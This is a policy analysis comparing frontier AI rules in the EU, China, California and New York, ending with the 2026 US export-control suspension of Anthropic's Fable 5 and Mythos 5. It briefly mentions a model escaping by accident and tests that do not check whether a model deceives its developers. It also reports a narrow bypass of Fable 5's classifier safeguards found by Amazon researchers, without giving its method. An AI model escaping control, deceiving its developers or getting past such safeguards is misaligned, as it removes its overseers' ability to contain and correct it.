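Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can punish companies for the summer's incidents. The companies can point to the Act's exclusion for testing before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company is still using for research, development or prototyping. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the law to Soares as "product legislation", which makes its powers hard to apply to something that isn't yet a product.

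The Commission replies that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Article 55 supports this reading because it lists development among the sources of risk that providers must assess. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the company later sells the model in Europe. The company is then the provider of a product on the market, and the Commission can ask whether it dealt properly with risks that arose during development. The exclusion looks much stronger for a model that never goes on sale. The rule on real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much, since a model that escapes by accident is not in a planned trial of its intended purpose. A developer that keeps its riskiest model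 off the European market may therefore have to answer fewer questions from the Commission than one that sells it there with careful safeguards.

### China: approval before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology but don't offer generative AI services to the public there. The Measures therefore don't cover a Chinese company that trains a model, of any size, only for its own staff or for customers abroad.

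China's government proposed licensing every service in its April 2023 draft, but later abandoned that plan. The final text requires an assessment and an algorithm filing with the CAC only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators interpret this broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

A company first tests its service, or hires someone to test it, and submits the results to the provincial branch of the CAC. The branch runs its own checks and passes the application to the national office. Once the national office accepts the filing, the company can open the service to the public. Companies that build an application on someone else's approved model follow a simpler local procedure. Although the law calls this a filing, it works much like a licence, because a chatbot that needs one can't lawfully launch without it. Abiri cites the case of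 Baidu, which waited about six months in 2023, until two weeks after the Measures took effect. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had accepted 346 services.

A technical standard from February 2024 set out the tests. A company needed a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright. Reviewers drew at least 1,000 questions from it, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a separate set of harmless questions.

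China's rules affect training mainly by regulating data. Providers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information where the law requires it. Under the 2024 standard, a company had to sample each source before collecting data from it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample was illegal or harmful. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 items from the training data, and at least 96 percent of those had to be acceptable. Inspectors can ask a provider to explain where its data came from, how much there was and how workers labelled it.

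This is closer supervision of training data than the EU's published summary provides, but most of it is meant to control what a chatbot tells the Chinese public. The tests don't measure how well a model could attack a computer network or deceive its developers, and the Measures set no threshold for training compute. A company could therefore satisfy the CAC while training a dangerous model internally.

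Later rules also start at the market. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. The 2024 standard became a national standard in November 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, combines state support for AI research with a general commitment to monitor risks. In December 2025, the CAC proposed additional rules for chatbots that imitate human companions and are offered to the public.

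### Why rivals can live with a condition of entry

A rule on sale applies to every company that sells in a market. If France alone required a licence for large training runs, Mistral, a French developer, would have to wait for permission while OpenAI trained in the United States and sold to Mistral's customers. If the EU instead requires a safety evaluation for every large model on its market, neither company can win European customers by skipping the evaluation, and European developers have less reason to lobby against the rule.

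Foreign companies also have a strong reason to cooperate with the regulator, because Europe is a large, rich market. The Commission's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first information requests went to providers around the world.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. ChatGPT came back about four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. In January 2025 the same authority acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its model's parameters, so Italians could still download the model and run it themselves. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the EU's duties cover open-weight models with systemic risk, but people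 could still run such a model after a recall.

Rules for one market sometimes change a company's behaviour everywhere, because keeping separate versions costs more than following the strictest rule. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to do it twice. A European requirement on training data or security during training could therefore also affect the model that Americans use. Companies can much more easily vary safeguards and release dates by country.

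Regulators can use market access to require testing and disclosure far more easily than to slow development. Suppose a company earns 20 percent of its revenue in Europe. It will pay for an evaluation that costs 1 percent of its revenue. But if Europe asked it to train more slowly, the delay would also put at risk the 80 percent it earns elsewhere, so it would do better to leave Europe or release its models there later.

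China has even less influence over the leading US developers, because they sell so little there. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and Anthropic has since barred companies under Chinese control. China has more influence over a company like Apple, which sells phones there and needed an AI partner acceptable to the authorities. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had chosen his company. The Measures also let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

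### Delays, and products missing from Europe

A market that applies the same rules to every seller still faces pressure from outside. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend major parts of the AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were hurting Europe's ability to compete. The US government was also pressing the EU over its digital laws, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that regulated US technology companies.

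The Commission kept the August 2025 start date for the rules on general-purpose models, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying the separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Parliament and the member states agreed, and the EU published the amending law on July 24, 2026, nine days before many of those rules were due to apply. The rules will now apply to most high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

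In the law's recitals, the EU blames late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is credible, since a company can't easily follow a standard that doesn't exist. But the EU also cites the need to enable innovation, and lawmakers eased other duties at the same time. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it sufficiently.

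The amendments left the 10^25 FLOP presumption in place, and the duties on frontier models went ahead. One likely reason is that these duties fall on a few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European firms that buy or build AI systems. This suggests that a market rule is easiest to keep when few of the companies it burdens employ local voters.

Companies have also kept products out of Europe, or brought them late:

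- Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator.
- Apple released its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024. iPhone users in the EU got them in March 2025. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.
- Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its next models able to process images from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2, which followed in September, excluded companies and individuals based in the EU from using those models directly.

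These cases are weak evidence against the AI Act in particular. All three decisions came before its duties on general-purpose models began, and the companies were mostly concerned about privacy or competition law. The companies also had an interest in making European regulation look burdensome. Still, Europeans waited for months, and the developers meanwhile kept training and selling elsewhere.

European leaders have started looking for ways to influence AI development beyond their own market. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would bring leading AI companies together to discuss how to pace the technology. A Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. By November the EU was again seeking a global agreement, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Officials in Brussels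 hoped the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would make an agreement easier to reach. They also warned that competition was pushing powerful models onto the market without enough testing.

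## California and New York: from conditions on training to published safety plans

Two US states tried to limit frontier developers more directly than the European Union does. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that set conditions on training and banned the use or release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar ban in 2025. California's governor vetoed the first bill and New York's governor had the second rewritten, so both states now mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents.

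### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

Several duties applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft, including by attackers as capable as a foreign intelligence service. It had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and put senior staff in charge of following it. The plan had to explain how the company would test for dangers, including the possibility that someone would use the model to build a harmful one.

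The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It didn't have to recall copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters had to check who their customers were and whether they meant to train a covered model, and they had to be able to shut down those customers' runs.

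Once these precautions were in place, a developer could train a model of any size without an official's approval. But the bill referred to a "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk. To judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its precautions with those of rivals that had similar models. This would have exposed a company that was more careless than its competitors, but the standard might have fallen if they all became careless.

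The bill's strictest limit applied after training. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also could not use such a model itself, except to train or evaluate that model. The exception seems too narrow to cover using one dangerous model to build the next, so this limit would also have restricted development.

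From 2026, developers would have needed an independent audit every year. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation, and could have sought fines if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $100 million and $300 million if that compute cost $1 billion.

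*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that European lawmakers had never seriously considered requiring a shutdown capability or imposing duties on computing providers. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

### Arguments about competition and arguments about scope

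OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that Congress should handle the national security risks. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. If he was right, a company that moved its laboratory to Texas would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. California would then have used access to its market to set conditions on training.

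Other opponents worried that the bill would hurt startups. Wiener answered that its cost thresholds would exempt most of them, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Developers of open-weight models had a stronger objection. The bill's restriction on release took account of modified copies, which these developers can't control. A company like Meta might therefore have had to keep a capable model's weights private, while a rival that sold access through its own servers could have released a similar model with safeguards.

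The industry was divided. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it found parts of the text worrying or unclear. Elon Musk, who owned the competing developer xAI, supported the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His stated reasons were mostly about its scope. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. It could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic functions, regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wrote that any law should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing.

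The veto message says much less about competition. Newsom noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. Michigan Public (2024) described the veto in the context of Silicon Valley's part in a global AI race, but the message itself doesn't mention foreign rivals or companies leaving the state. Newsom also rejected the argument that states should leave the matter to the federal government, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

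Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been the decisive ones. Earlier that month he had told a technology conference that he was worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold, places most of its duties on companies with large revenues, and also doesn't distinguish between high-risk and routine uses. If scope had been his main objection, he should have found SB 53 hard to sign too. The clearest difference between the two bills is that SB 53 imposes fewer demands on developers.

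### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the risks of frontier models. The group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency. Wiener also wrote the new bill, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

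GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law kept the safety plan, now called a frontier AI framework, along with incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the conditions on starting a training run, the shutdown capability, the duties on computing providers, and the ban on using or releasing dangerous models. CSIS reports that legislators added compulsory outside audits in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. Instead, developers only have to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

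Most duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must describe how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it secures unreleased models. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, but the law doesn't limit that use.

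SB 53 requires less reporting of model theft than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft of a model's parameters if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 allows 15 days, and counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government quietly copied a frontier model, the developer might not have to report it under SB 53, even though the theft could change the race between the two countries.

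SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a company promises not to release a model above some level of danger and then does so, the attorney general can sue. But the company decides what to promise, and it can weaken the promise later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

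Mowshowitz's *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* described that bill's safeguards as mostly a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 53 keeps that duty. The leading developers already published such policies voluntarily, so the law required few of them to change what they did. Anthropic endorsed it, arguing that without a legal requirement, competition would tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. This is a reasonable defence of a modest law. The law stops a company from gaining an advantage by no longer publishing its policy, but a company can still gain one by training faster or accepting more risk.

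Outsiders can't always tell which developers SB 53 covers. CSIS found three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and concluded that the law would in practice cover only those two companies. Two is almost certainly too few. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and SB 53 counts the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anthropic has published a compliance framework under the law, so it evidently considers itself covered.

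### How New York lost its limit on deployment

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025. It forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It had no shutdown requirement and imposed no duties on developers before training.

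This bar also covered the developer's own use of the model, because the definition of "deploy" included it. The definition made exceptions for developing that same model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law, but not for developing a different model. A company with a dangerous model that was good at AI research might therefore have had to stop using it for that research, even if it never planned to sell it. The attorney general could seek a court order against a violation, or fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat violations.

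Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only if the legislature changed the bill. She first proposed a near-copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators won back a few stricter measures. Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

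Her official reason was that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The objection has some merit, because a company can't be sure in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable. Legislators could have answered it with a more precise limit, such as a ban on releasing models that fail specified tests, but the amendments removed the original limit altogether.

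The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original text and replaces it mostly with California's wording. "Deploy" now means only making a model available to others. New York remains stricter than California in a few respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. A new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting requirements. However, CSIS notes that the final act has no whistleblower protections. The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

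One clause of New York's act sets up a register of developers. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. Although this wording resembles a limit on development, the statement only has to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The act gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. A future legislature could attach stricter conditions to the register.

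| Version | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Security, shutdown capability and safety plan before the start | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | Barred if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 (2025) | Published plan covers security of unreleased models | Risk summaries sent to the state | Published risk summary |
| RAISE as first passed (2025) | No conditions before the start | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | Barred if the risk is unreasonable |
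| RAISE as amended (2026) | Company details on file; plan as in SB 53 | Risk summaries sent to the state | Published risk summary |

Both legislatures were willing to pass a binding limit, California's by an overwhelming majority. The limits failed when they reached a governor, after companies had lobbied against them. As a result, nobody found out whether a state could have enforced conditions on training or whether developers would have left. Illinois legislators went further than SB 53 in 2026 by approving SB 315, which requires the outside evaluations that California had dropped. Like the final laws in California and New York, SB 315 has no shutdown requirement.

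### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. Republicans tried again that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). On December 11 President Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

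An executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes later federal attempts to override state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

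However, pressure can lead a state to weaken its law even without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based mainly on notices. Elsewhere, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order Trump had signed six months earlier, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

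The main attempt at a compromise in Congress singles out state rules on development. A House draft from June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still regulate the businesses that deploy AI and the people who use it.

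This division reflects the argument that a developer can't easily train one model to fifty different standards, whereas a state can regulate how local employers use AI without affecting how others use it. The argument is weaker against the laws that states have passed. New York copied most of California's text, so a developer can largely reuse its paperwork, and neither state tells developers how to train a model.

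In November 2026 the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed instead that federal law set a minimum and that states be allowed to keep laws that protect people better. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the prospects for that version. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill also has to get past a president who prefers light regulation. At the end of November Congress had still not passed a law overriding state laws, and New York's amended act was a month from taking effect.

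## Mythos and Fable 5: a model withheld from sale and a model taken off sale

Neither California nor New York ended up banning the release of dangerous models, but a letter from the US Commerce Department had nearly that effect in June 2026. The department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two new models, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night. Two months earlier, the company had chosen to withhold a similar model from general sale. The case therefore includes both a voluntary supply restriction and a government-imposed one, on closely related products and within a few months of each other.

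### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, along with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive security work. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, plus forty more organisations that run critical infrastructure. Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits.

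Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of unknown flaws, one of them 27 years old. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. Detecting one known flaw is much easier than finding thousands of new ones, but an objection like his came up again in June.

Despite the restriction, a few unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

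In late April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, an unnamed official told the *Wall Street Journal*. The official worried about misuse, and also that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without degrading service for federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. The second concern has little to do with safety, since the government was protecting its own service.

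The objection didn't hold for long. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

Competition also weakened the restriction. On April 23 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of vetted defenders. The model was worse than Mythos at finding flaws, but it was available to security teams that Anthropic had left off its list.

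### Three days on sale

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. An older model, Opus 4.8, responds to the blocked requests instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless security questions too, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still find nothing dangerous.

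Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company expected that someone would eventually find one.

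Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a narrower way past the safeguards, and the government learned of it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

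The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

### How an export-control letter works

Most US export controls rely on public lists. A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send a listed item to certain countries. No entry covered AI models. The Biden administration had planned one for model weights, the trained parameters, but the Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025.

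BIS can also send a company a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, requiring it to get a licence for a particular item, even one that was not previously controlled. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022 before it published wider controls on chips (Export Compliance Daily, 2023).

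Those letters usually concern particular customers, often in China, but the one to Anthropic was far broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get an individual licence before sharing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national anywhere, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

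"Anywhere" included the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the country is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents but covers, for example, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but it shut out Americans too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An American address or bank card doesn't prove citizenship. Many people also use the models through software that their employer or a supplier has built, so Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' staff and contractors. With a month's notice, it might have set up checks and kept serving verified Americans, but the order allowed no time for that.

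The shutdown came less than seven hours after the letter. The European Commission, by contrast, gained its enforcement powers in August and had announced no penalty against a frontier developer by early December. Commerce was quick partly because other departments did not review the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, confirmed this to a House committee in July and said no such review was needed, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications.

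The speed also depended on how Anthropic sells its models. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse where inspectors can count the stock. That is a strong objection to controls on open-weight models, because anyone can copy them. But Fable 5 did have a chokepoint, because it ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners could close to customers.

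### Two accounts of the danger

Commerce gave no details of the danger in its letter, so the government's case comes mostly from what officials said later. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), by a law professor, sets out both sides' accounts. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown a bypass that made a cyber weapon operable. In his view, Anthropic had put sales of a consumer product ahead of safety.

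At the July hearing, a congresswoman asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House. Kessler replied that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources who gave another possible motive, the fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos's abilities through Fable.

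Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's attempt to reproduce Amazon's result with other models. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration. The eight it names include Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

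Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so the government could check. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If the comparison is right, the order did not stop attackers from getting the help described in Amazon's report, because they could get it from models still on sale. Commerce had no authority over the company that made one of those models.

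The comparison doesn't show whether a determined attacker could have gone further. Amazon had shown that the safeguards could fail in one place, and those safeguards restricted access to the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replies that the failure was within its safety margin, among requests that it blocks even though they are probably harmless. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon found. But the government's case depends on what might have followed, and officials have said too little for outsiders to judge it.

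### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government had at least a plausible legal argument. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's text, which Bloomberg published on June 16, and is more sceptical. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted people of every foreign nationality and didn't say which military-intelligence uses it meant. It also cited a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

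A more basic problem is that a customer who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on the server. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and the agency has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

Commerce could reply that access can amount to release, because a rival can collect huge numbers of a model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reconstructing the source code of ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously do this from a finished program, but giving the program to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make the program a controlled release, it is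 hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

Rozenshtein considers two other theories. Controls on the weights would have a stronger legal basis, but they would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers. Commerce could instead treat particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. Banning all foreign access would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Lawmakers would have had less reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered remote access.

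Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court had little time to review them. A weak legal basis may be enough for a short emergency order, since a company will usually comply first and argue afterwards. A year-long ban would give judges time to rule and customers more reason to sue.

### What the order left alone

The order named two models. Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cybersecurity abilities.

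The order also did not limit training. Anthropic could keep building its next model and could reassign any chips that had been serving Fable's customers. It released Mythos 5.1 two months after the suspension ended.

The order did affect development in one way. It covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, so some of the company's researchers could no longer work with its best models. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might exclude the people needed to fix the problem and, if it lasted, make it hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad. A long ban could have slowed Anthropic's research more through its effect on staff than through lost sales.

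### Partial clearance, and a limit on OpenAI

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background, which reportedly reduced friction.

On June 26 Lutnick cited "significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations. Bove says the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Tech Policy Press reports that the clearance also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

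Fable 5 stayed off sale, so for a few days the government allowed the model with fewer safeguards and blocked the one with more. This made some sense because officials could check the names on a list, while Fable 5, the general version, relied on safeguards that Amazon had got past. Anthropic had taken a similar approach in April, when it released Mythos Preview only to buyers it had chosen.

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on the same day, after two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to hold back the general release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The administration would approve customers one by one, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump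 administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

OpenAI complied with the request but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. According to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, the White House cleared the model for general release on July 9 after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. The general release therefore came 13 days after the preview began.

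Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just seen the government force its rival's best products off the market, so it had good reason to agree. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to new models. In July, Kessler made the threat fairly plain by telling lawmakers that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow that route.

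### Did the government single out Anthropic?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the letter arrived. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a district judge ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's label in September.

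Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that Commerce had not explained why it chose only Anthropic's models.

The limit on GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the government was not acting purely on a vendetta against Anthropic. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, yet within two weeks the government had restricted its next model too. OpenAI agreed to a request and Sacks says Anthropic refused one, which may explain why the two companies were treated differently. Officials seem to have improvised as each powerful model appeared, and to have been much harsher towards Anthropic, which they already disliked.

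Such improvisation has its own drawbacks. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters rather than rules that apply to everyone. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, expected companies to spend their time "competing for political favors" instead of building better products.

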